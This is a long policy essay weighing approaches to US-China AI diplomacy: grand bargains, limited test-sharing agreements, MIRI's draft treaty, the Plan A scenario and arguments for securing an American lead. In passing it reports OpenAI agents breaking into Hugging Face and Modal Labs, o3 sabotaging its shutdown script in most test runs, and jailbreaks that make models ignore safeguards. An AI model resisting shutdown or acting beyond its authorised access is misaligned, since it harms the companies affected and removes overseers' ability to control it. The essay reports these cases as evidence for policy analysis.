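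Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that he spent eight days visiting AI institutes and companies, including Huawei, in four Chinese cities. He was surprised that people there brought up AI safety before he did. His friends in the Biden administration, who had put the chip controls in place, had led him to expect the opposite. They said they would gladly have discussed an arms-control arrangement for AI, but that China had no "muscle memory" of the Cuban missile crisis. If they were wrong, a week of visits revealed something important that American policymakers had missed, and closer contact might reveal more.

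But visitors learn only what their hosts will show or discuss, so a government could keep a secret project from them. Mallaby found out what some Chinese researchers think, which is useful for negotiating an agreement but much less so for verifying one. Contact on a larger scale might reveal more. If thousands of researchers moved between the two countries' laboratories, a secret project would be harder to staff without anyone noticing, and a government that suddenly called its researchers home would alert the other side.

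Soviet and Western physicists exchanged ideas about arms control at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War, and Deudney thinks such meetings influenced Soviet policy. This is evidence for Wright's view that contact matters, but it also suggests that useful contact can begin before relations improve.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Wright, raised the harder objection that even the fiercest China hawks would like to cooperate if they could, just as the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would have been happy to be friends with Moscow. They doubt that any institution could make cooperation safe when each side might gain by cheating. Wright answered mostly with psychology. He wants people to develop "cognitive empathy," an understanding of how things look to someone else that doesn't necessarily involve sharing their feelings or agreeing with them. This might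 correct mistakes like the one Mallaby's friends seem to have made, but it does not solve the commitment problem.

### Billiard balls and eggs

In *Bounding Power*, Deudney offers a more general reason for rivals to restrain each other. He argues that security means avoiding both anarchy, in which no authority restrains anyone, and hierarchy, in which one authority becomes too strong for anyone to restrain, and that the area that must avoid both grows as technology advances. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig summarizes the history behind this argument. States have grown larger as weapons became too destructive for small states to protect their people. The industrial warfare of the Second World War overwhelmed states of European size and left two continental superpowers. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles then made even continental states too small to protect their people.

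Realists, who see world politics as a contest for power among states with no authority above them, often compare states to billiard balls, which can bang into one another without breaking. Deudney argues in a 2024 chapter that nuclear weapons turned states into eggs. Making an egg bigger does not help it survive a collision, so he proposes an egg carton, a set of mutual restraints that keep states from destroying one another. States would dismantle their deployed nuclear weapons, monitor each other's remaining facilities, and open their weapons laboratories to one another, an idea he takes from the physicist Niels Bohr. They would keep the right to withdraw. He rejects a world government because it might become a tyranny.

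If Deudney is right, a state that accepts limits in exchange for limits on its rival is protecting itself, however much it dislikes the rival. The theory applies to AI to the extent that AI could destroy everyone, and it fits the risk of losing control of AI especially well. Deudney acknowledges that governments have mostly followed other advice about nuclear weapons. Some strategists believe that better weapons and plans can keep a state safe. Others rely on deterrence, with diplomacy and arms control to keep it stable.

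His theory calls for deep restraint but not for a broad settlement. The order he proposes would regulate only the most destructive technologies, so in principle Washington and Beijing could adopt something like it and keep disputing tariffs and islands. Hans Morgenthau, a leading Cold War realist, explained why this might not work. In a 1960 passage that Craig quotes, he wrote that a "mutually satisfactory settlement of the power contest is a precondition for disarmament." States build weapons because they are competing for power, and will not give them up while the competition lasts. The strategist Colin Gray was even more pessimistic, calling arms control "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible."

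Morgenthau urged Washington and Moscow to negotiate over particular disputes, pursue arms control and resume diplomatic contacts without waiting for a broad settlement. He thought only actual disarmament required an end to the contest. Something similar is probably true of AI. A government can exchange accident reports with an enemy because it loses little if the enemy cheats. Forgoing superintelligence because a rival promises to do the same is much closer to disarmament. People who want both countries to forgo it therefore have good reason to seek a settlement, though one may not be needed just to exchange accident reports.

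Craig, who believes that only a world state could end the nuclear danger, objects that Russia and China would reject Deudney's order because the United States would end up running it. This objection applies less to Wright's proposal, since he wants neither country to dominate AI and does not ask China to become a democracy. Craig also argues that it is inconsistent to call a danger urgent and then wait for illiberal states to become liberal, and much the same objection applies to waiting for two rivals to get along.

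### Wu Xinbo's terms

Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists in detail what a settlement might contain. In *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Wu (2025) asks both governments to concede something on almost every major dispute.

| Dispute | What Beijing would do | What Washington would do |
|---|---|---|
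| Trade | Buy more American products | Loosen export controls aimed at China and stop blacklisting civilian firms such as Huawei |
| Investment | Encourage investment in American factories and open its service industry further | Remove obstacles to Chinese investment and ease limits on American investment in China |
| Technology | Ease its limits on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals | Reduce its ban on technology flows to China |
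| Korea | Help guarantee a peace arrangement and dissuade South Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons | The same |
| South China Sea | Clarify its claims, promise not to expand them, and refrain from using its military superiority to extend control | Intervene less and support China's talks with its neighbors |
| Taiwan | Keep to "peaceful reunification" and try to curtail military activity around the island | Ensure that Taipei makes no overt move toward independence, and accept any formula acceptable to both sides |
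| Military encounters | Be more open about its maneuvers | Rein in close reconnaissance and naval operations near China's coast |

The technology exchange matters most for AI. Wu does not single out AI chips, but the chip controls are among the most important American restrictions on technology exports to China. He thinks such restrictions have backfired by prompting Beijing to invest more in its own technology and costing American firms their Chinese sales. In return for looser restrictions, China would relax its hold on rare earths, metals needed for products from batteries to radar. Wu does not expect a settlement to eliminate the American trade deficit, which he attributes to low American saving and the dollar's international role.

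He is also resigned to North Korea's nuclear program, which he thinks no country is likely to reverse. He would therefore revive the Four Party Talks of the 1990s, in which China, the United States and the two Koreas discussed peace on the peninsula. He warns that if South Korea built a bomb, Japan would very likely follow.

Wu asks less of Washington on Taiwan than Glaser did, since the United States would not have to renounce the island's defense. But the order of events favors Beijing, which would make "a good-faith effort" to curtail its military activities once Washington had followed through on restraining Taipei. Beijing would concede more in the South China Sea, where it would have to say exactly what it claims and be more flexible in negotiating a code of conduct with Southeast Asian countries.

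Wu mentions AI in only one sentence of the essay, at the end of a list of subjects for strategic dialogue that begins with nuclear, space and cyber threats. Wu's case is based on preventing a war, most likely over Taiwan, and on the prosperity of both countries, so it would be just as strong if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe still has reason to support the bargain, because it could remove one cause of war and reduce the fear that drives the race, but Wu does not explain how it would make any laboratory safer.

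Wu's timetable would trouble them too. He wants negotiations to start with economics and to use the trust gained there to take on regional security and the reform of international institutions. Washington might therefore loosen its technology controls early on and discuss the dangers of AI only later, when it had less to offer.

In practice the two subjects have moved together. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up boards on trade and investment. Inkstick's *After the Trump-Xi Summit, What's Next for the US and China* says Washington intends these boards for non-sensitive sectors. The summit also produced a formal dialogue on AI safety, which Wright understood to focus narrowly on cybersecurity. This suggests that warmer relations help, but also that the two governments could start talking about AI without settling their disputes over Taiwan or the South China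 Sea.

### Will the thaw last?

Evan Medeiros, who worked on Asia policy in Barack Obama's White House, disapproves of how relations have recently improved. In *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*, he warned before the Beijing summit that Trump's policy was closer to accommodating China than to the détente of the 1970s. The administration had agreed to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, removed officials who favored tighter technology controls and offered to discuss arms sales to Taiwan with Beijing. Medeiros fears that China will use the pause in tensions to overtake the United States.

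Medeiros also doubts that the friendly spell between Trump and Xi can last. American and Chinese interests diverge on security, technology, economics and global governance, and he regards weakening American power as a core aim of Chinese strategy. Their friendliness doesn't remove these differences, so he expects a "snapback" to harsher competition. Trump might turn on China, as he did in 2020, after a bad result in the November 2026 midterm elections or because he came to think that Beijing was playing him. The Democrats might attack him for weakness. Trump and Xi were still making agreements in Shenzhen that November, but that is too soon to prove Medeiros wrong.

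Others describe the thaw in similar terms. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, called it a "tactical truce" in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), and expected relative stability for the rest of the year. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, saw the Beijing summit as a way to manage the pace of escalation, with each pause used to prepare the next round of pressure.

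Medeiros's account also poses a problem for Wright, who counts on deep economic ties to build understanding. In 2025 both governments used those ties against each other. Washington raised tariffs above 150 percent, and Beijing cut off critical minerals, then widened the cutoff when the Americans tried to add technology controls in October. Each is now trying to depend less on the other. The Trump administration hopes to close its gap in minerals within one or two years, though most experts think it will need at least five. Hsiao, however, attributes the truce to each government's recognition of how much the other can hurt its economy. If she is right, interdependence helped end the crisis as well as worsen it, and the truce may weaken as the two countries become less dependent on each other, which would be a reason to seek a settlement soon.

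Defenders of a settlement can reply that the thaw is fragile because it has resolved so little. Wu would answer Medeiros's fears about Chinese ambition by arguing that China cannot dominate the region if the United States, Japan and others resist, and that the United States will remain the most powerful country for the foreseeable future. Medeiros would presumably say that this depends on the United States continuing to compete.

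Advocates of a settlement can also defend accommodation itself. Defense Priorities' *Accommodation* (2026) calls it an "underutilized strategy" for great-power rivals, and notes that commentators have likened Trump's stance on Taiwan to Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany. That comparison holds only to the extent that Beijing's aims resemble Hitler's. Outsiders cannot observe China's aims directly, and a settlement would be most dangerous if Washington misjudged them.

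The domestic politics are less one-sided than Medeiros suggests. The Maritime Executive's *Washington Is Beginning to Accept China's Rise* quotes the Democratic congressman Adam Smith, who argues that both countries are "going to exist" and must adjust to that. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a survey in which Republicans and Democrats differ distinctly on many questions about China, so there may be no consensus to return to. But a bargain with the support of just one party may last only until the next election.

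A broad settlement can also cause new disputes if its terms are vague. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* warns Washington against adopting Xi's phrase for the relationship, because Chinese officials and media would then call any unwelcome American action a violation of the supposed consensus. A specific agreement, such as one to report AI accidents within a day, would be harder to use this way.

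In Deudney's account of the end of the Cold War, Moscow and Washington became partial allies and made large cuts in their nuclear forces, but relations then slowly worsened and their arms control agreements broke down. Arms control seems to depend on the wider relationship, as supporters of a settlement say, but even that settlement did not last, which gives their critics some support too.

### Realism and the shortage of time

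Singer rejects a grand bargain as unrealistic and undesirable. He gives little direct argument for this, though the rest of his commentary suggests one. Between 2024 and 2026 China began to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. On this account, the Geneva talks failed because only one side was ready to discuss the worst dangers, and the other became ready without a settlement of the countries' other disputes.

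The trade truce came in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from shared fear and how much from better relations. Wright expects that even a narrow dialogue will naturally widen as AI advances, provided the two countries avoid a rupture over something else, which he admits is "a big if."

The most serious difficulty is that a settlement may take too long. Wu credits Nixon's 1972 visit to China with starting a relationship that strengthened over the next two decades. If human-level AI arrives within one decade, as many people expect, a settlement that takes two decades will come too late. The change in how people think that Wright hopes for may take longer still, and the podcast host Kaiser Kuo, in *But China!*, asked whether making moral progress a condition of governing AI is "hopeless on a short clock." Asialink's *China and America must get serious about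 AI Risk* recommends that the two governments begin talking at once, even if modestly, because diplomatic breakthroughs will be hard to reach.

Supporters of a settlement can point out that relations sometimes change fast. The Cold War ended within a few years of Gorbachev's new thinking, to almost everyone's surprise. Washington and Beijing went from a trade war in the spring of 2025 to a truce by the fall. At Davos in 2026, the political scientist Graham Allison suggested that Trump and Xi might agree on a new joint communiqué about Taiwan, according to Geopolitechs' *Graham Allison at Davos*. But a settlement reached this quickly might not last, because a leader who reverses policy within six months can do so again.

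A more practical reply is to drop the demand that relations improve first. The two governments could make limited AI agreements now and use any time gained to work on the rest of the relationship. Wright could accept this, since he wants AI to slow down and welcomes the existing dialogue. Supporters of a settlement would then start roughly where Singer does, but they would still disagree with him about chip controls. Wu wants Washington to loosen the controls early, while Singer refuses to trade them for promises about safety.

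## The case for limited AI agreements between states that remain rivals

In 1961, the year the Berlin Wall went up, Schelling and Halperin described arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. They did not think Washington and Moscow had to make peace before they could reach agreements. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the superpowers went on to cooperate to prevent accidental nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons, and treats the safety of the most advanced AI as today's equivalent.

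The terms of an agreement would determine how far Washington and Beijing could follow that example without settling their disputes over trade or Taiwan. Proposals range from comparing tests to halting research for decades.

### Comparing tests and giving warnings

Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks. Carmakers crash-test their cars before selling them, but AI developers have few agreed tests. Officials could discuss how to organize red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before release. Each side would withhold some information, such as the prompts it uses to try to extract sensitive data from models, and any specialist knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. Singer wants the American negotiators to take advice from AI companies, which know their models best, but to remember that the companies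 have their own interests.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan describes a similar approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel." Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and the two would tell each other about emerging threats and how to detect them. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Sheehan doesn't expect the two countries to trust each other. A Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously may be lying, but a long technical conversation often shows whether anyone on the other side has thought hard about it.

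The same reasoning supports incident warnings. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If either company had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might well have taken the accident for an American attack. A prompt warning would have embarrassed Washington somewhat and revealed something about what the agents could do, but avoiding a crisis would have been well worth it.

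### Reassuring the Communist Party

In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and Grace Werner want the United States to convince China's leaders that it does not mean to use AI to undermine their rule. They expect China to build very powerful AI even if it stays behind, because it has plenty of skilled engineers and chip controls can only delay it. If the Communist Party believed that American AI threatened its survival, it might cut corners on safety, merge its developers into one national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. It could also move much faster than the United States to build a data center using 5 or 10 gigawatts, about the output of five or ten large nuclear reactors.

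The United States could offer this kind of reassurance and still compete to win customers and build the best models. But the reassurance would be hard to make credible, since any president can break a predecessor's promise. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington pay to repair security flaws in open-source software, which is used all over the world. This might persuade Beijing a little, because a government planning to break into Chinese networks would rather leave the flaws unrepaired.

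Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe a US promise not to subvert them with AI if they thought Washington was trying to do so by other means. The promise therefore also raises the question of whether the United States accepts Communist rule in China, one of the oldest between the two countries. Brundage and Werner think Trump could reassure Chinese leaders more easily than his predecessors could because he cares less about defending a liberal international order.

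### The developers' letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that automation.

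The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories did not ask for a pause, and Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Someone who wanted to stop AI development for decades could sign it alongside someone who wanted a way to stop it in an emergency and hoped never to use it. The letter is good evidence that many developers feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but weak evidence for any particular treaty. Sam Altman, the OpenAI chief executive who has long advocated fast development, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He added, in an interview quoted by Axios, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

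Rival states could sign a treaty that would restrict AI only if models came close to posing a global threat, as a 2025 commentary in the South China Morning Post proposes. A network of national safety institutes, expanded to include China, would judge when that had happened. A government that doubted the danger would give up little by signing, since it would expect the restrictions never to apply. The treaty's weakness is its trigger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how they build the next one.

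### The MIRI draft

That last argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years and wants governments to stop well short of it. Its staff published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the United States and China would form an Executive Council to govern the agreement and could later add other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

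The proposal calls for almost every country to join, encouraged by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, pressured by sanctions. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low enough to rule out training another model on the scale of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could keep using existing models. Anyone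 with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Every year, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third. After five years the same ability would take 243 (3<sup>5</sup>) times less computation, so a developer could match a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with one of about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, too small to need approval. The draft would therefore prohibit work on better ways of training general AI, and anything that would make inspections easier to evade, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them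 and encourage whistleblowers.

If a state defied the ban, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI development by other means. The halt might last for decades. Members could lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. They also acknowledge that neither government is willing to sign the treaty, and suggest working towards it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A council of two would also have no obvious way to break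 a tie.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan that would slow AI down without stopping it for decades. *AI 2040* presents its recommended course, called Plan A, as a story. In it, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and Washington reaches an agreement with Beijing in 2029.

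The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find about 98.5 percent of the existing ones. They would move these into licensed data centers, where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that there would be no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, but the companies would have to publish how they train their models. Other countries with large AI programs or a role in chipmaking would join later.

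In the early 2030s companies resume training stronger systems, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. Around 2035 they pause when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centers and use them to work on alignment and other problems. If the work succeeds, development restarts and superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than the authors think it would have otherwise. If it fails, the pause can continue.

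A breakout late in the agreement could be very fast because the world would have far more chips by then. The proposed remedy is for each government to destroy the data centers it built under the deal if the deal collapses, before the other can seize them. China would build its new data centers in Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia.

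In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, gives several reasons why someone who fears superintelligence would still allow AI progress to continue. Arms control agreements eventually break down, so the two countries should use the time while they have it. A cheater with the missing 1.5 percent of chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. A secret project would also need a smaller and smaller facility as chips and algorithms improved.

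MIRI would address the last of these problems by banning the research. It disagrees more deeply with Plan A about whether AI can help make AI safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems would be trustworthy or capable enough to solve alignment, while Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve it without AI even in a decade. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but he expected people working with AI to settle on wrong answers. He thought the plan might still produce evidence that would persuade leaders to stop altogether.

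According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites their estimate of about a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Since the deal has to last from 2029 to 2040, that estimate implies about even odds that it survives as planned.

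### Are these agreements still limited?

Both designs are limited agreements on paper because they cover only AI, but in the world Plan A describes, regulating AI would mean regulating most of the economy and much of each country's military power. Only 8 percent of Americans would have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the two governments would be capping economic growth at one doubling a year.

The disputes Singer wants to keep out would also return. Washington could hardly share control of the world's chip supply with Beijing while using chip controls to hold China back. The two governments would also need to arrange how to supervise Taiwan's chip factories, though they disagree about who should govern the island.

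Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he envisions to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. This is close to the continuous coordination Wright calls for, but it doesn't depend on good relations. As Kokotajlo notes, Moscow was spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time. The alliance shows that hostile governments can work together closely without settling their differences. It gives less reason to think they could do so for the eleven years Plan A would require, because the allies were fighting a common enemy and their alliance fell apart within a few years of victory.

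In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic on LessWrong objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. China's regulators approve it, the Americans are alarmed, and the US president and Xi bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a joint ban. The critic doubts that either country would put so much of its economy at the other's mercy without knowing what rules would apply in a dispute.

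One of Plan A's authors replied that open research with improvised bargaining would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but such bargaining would go badly if the two leaders were also in a standoff over Taiwan. The more an agreement depends on leaders resolving new disputes every few months, the more it needs the stable relationship that supporters of a broad settlement want.

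### Why some hawks want a treaty

Jeremie Harris came to the idea of a treaty through his distrust of China. As NonZero reports his argument, nobody knows how to prevent jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Harris therefore considers it certain that China will find ways to turn the most powerful American models into cyberweapons once companies release them. He thinks the United States should hold such models back for longer, but only if something holds China back too. "You're either going to need an international treaty or sub-threshold warfare," he said, the latter meaning sabotage and other hostile acts too small to start a war.

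A hawk can accept this reasoning without thinking any better of Beijing, as long as the United States can verify and enforce the treaty. Wright, who wants a treaty for quite different reasons, adds that sabotage might escalate into war.

A treaty and deterrence through sabotage can also overlap. MIRI's draft treaty would permit members to disrupt a violator's AI development as a last resort. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a proposed system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that bid for dominance. Such a threat might help sustain a treaty. Without a treaty to define violations, each government would have to guess which of its projects a rival might attack.

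### Would China use talks to gain time?

Other hawks consider any AI arms control a trap. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They instead favor denying China chips, software and cloud computing as broadly as possible and having the United States move as quickly as it can.

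The risk that China would stall is a poor argument against Singer's proposal, because comparing tests would not slow any American laboratory and China could not gain time by dragging out the talks. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials came only to bargain over chips. Dodge and Hochberg make a better argument when they point out that Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology, occasionally helped countries with their weapons programs. Discussing how to test a model for dangerous abilities might similarly teach someone how to build those abilities. Singer and Sheehan would therefore restrict what the two sides share.

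Binding limits are much more vulnerable to the objection. Alexander himself says that an enforced tie would suit China, since it is losing the race. Dodge and Hochberg say that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model files or engineering talent. But their own policy requires governments to track chips, and they admit that smugglers evade current controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If governments cannot track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they will also struggle to enforce a blockade.

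However, a failed treaty could harm the United States more than failed chip controls. When smugglers evade the controls, China gets some chips, but the United States keeps advancing. If China secretly broke a treaty, the United States might have stopped advancing in the meantime. To be worth having, a treaty therefore needs better tracking than chip controls do.

Racing has dangers of its own, and Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment that weighs against going as quickly as possible. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they had.

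### Would small steps change anything?

People who want a halt have the opposite complaint, that exchanging notes on testing would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Talks have not stopped the race so far. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security institute in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. CISS says the talks have deepened mutual understanding, and they have produced several reports, including three on terminology. Over the same period, China and the United States have both built far more powerful systems.

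Sheehan argues that a government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will assume there are none and race harder, so even modest contact could ease the competition somewhat. But he concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient." A more ambitious defense of limited agreements is that they prepare the way for larger ones. Officials who had spent two years comparing tests could probably agree on what level of AI ability is dangerous faster than officials who had never met. But they might also find the talks so comfortable that they never went further, and their leaders could cite the talks as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

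Time is also short if the forecasts behind the more demanding plans are right. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is before the agreement in his own scenario. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting would make a treaty harder to enforce, because chips would spread and governments might build secret facilities.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. He expects this to slow both countries because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. The United States could then ease the race before China had signed anything, but if he is wrong, it would lose some of its lead and bargaining power. *23 low-regret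 recommendations for AI policy* proposes developing verification technology for agreements between distrustful governments while extending the American lead, which would guard against that loss.

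## The case for securing a lead before negotiating

Many Americans who expect AI to become extremely powerful would rather negotiate with China after the United States has pulled well ahead, if they would negotiate at all. They think a long lead would give American laboratories time to make their systems safe and would keep the Chinese Communist Party from using superintelligence to dominate other countries. They also expect Beijing to accept American terms more readily once it knows it can't win.

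### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI might arrive around 2027 and superintelligence soon after. He argued that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists, who could make a century of military advances in less than ten years.

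Aschenbrenner's example was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition fought an Iraqi army of about its own size with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because AI could find the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers. If Fearon is right that a disarming strike would probably fail, the lead would be much less decisive than Aschenbrenner thought.

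Aschenbrenner expected China to compete hard once its leaders understood what was at stake. In the previous decade, it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it might be able to build larger data centers. It could also steal American algorithms. He believed someone could explain the essential recipe for a leading model in a one-hour call, and he wanted the laboratories locked down before such leaks erased the lead.

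He also planned to use some of the lead for safety. During the most dangerous period, when AI systems would be rapidly improving their successors, a careful government might need to stop for six months to check that it could still control them. A government that started two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but one that started only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably never pause.

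Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty signed during a close race as "fanciful." He noted that Washington and Moscow could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a cheater who secretly built more would have gained little. He argued that a limit on AI would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to cheat could threaten everyone else.

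Aschenbrenner would therefore offer Beijing a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. His precedent was the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb. But the Soviet Union, Washington's main rival, helped write the nonproliferation treaty and kept its own arsenal, whereas China would be accepting permanent inferiority.

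### Staying ahead in order to talk

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump expressing a similar view of the stakes: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who helps run AI policy and leads on economic relations with China, has tried to explain how winning and negotiating fit together. In a June speech reported in Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026), he ranked China's overtaking the United States above any danger to safety or jobs. He said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead." In September he went further, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, as ChinaTechNews reported in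 *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

Bessent has nevertheless promoted talks. In November he described a new dialogue with China on superintelligence, in which the two governments would compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He sees the lead as a condition of the talks and believes Washington must keep it throughout.

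Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, offers some firsthand evidence that pressure works. Before the May 2026 summit, he met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he writes that they all knew the American measures against Chinese AI in detail. They complained about export controls, blacklists and limits on using American chips remotely, and then asked to discuss managing risk instead of competing.

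Beall would tighten the controls and compete without restraint, but he would also set a "competition floor," below which the two governments would coordinate on AI weapons and runaway AI. He wanted the summit to produce one sentence acknowledging the shared risk, and each side to name an official with authority to work on it.

His meetings show that the controls hurt, but they are weaker evidence that the controls created Beijing's interest in safety. Beall says the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage. But the Chinese delegates wanted the chip controls lifted, so Washington had leverage and chose not to bargain with it. Washington was also ahead in AI at the time, so Bessent's explanation does not account for why Beijing later became more willing to discuss extreme risks. Singer's account of growing Chinese investment in safety research explains that change.

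Beijing can apply pressure too. The day before Bessent's June speech, it put ten American entities on an export control list, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. It also barred 46 American companies from government purchasing, in response to the Pentagon labeling Chinese technology firms as military companies. The Chinese news site Guancha reported both measures in *美财长大放厥词* ("US Treasury Secretary Talks Wild Nonsense," 2026).

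Some people want a lead whether or not it produces a bargain. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* in September 2025 that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race." He assumes that China's armed forces will use any AI its companies build, and that China is preparing to fight the United States.

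Chhabra also thinks the opportunity is temporary. He sees almost no chance of stopping China from learning to make advanced chips itself, so the American advantage in hardware may last only several years. He thought AI would probably become transformative within about three years. If both estimates are right, the United States would be furthest ahead when the lead mattered most. If AI takes longer, the controls might stop working first, and Washington would have been wiser to trade them away while they still worked.

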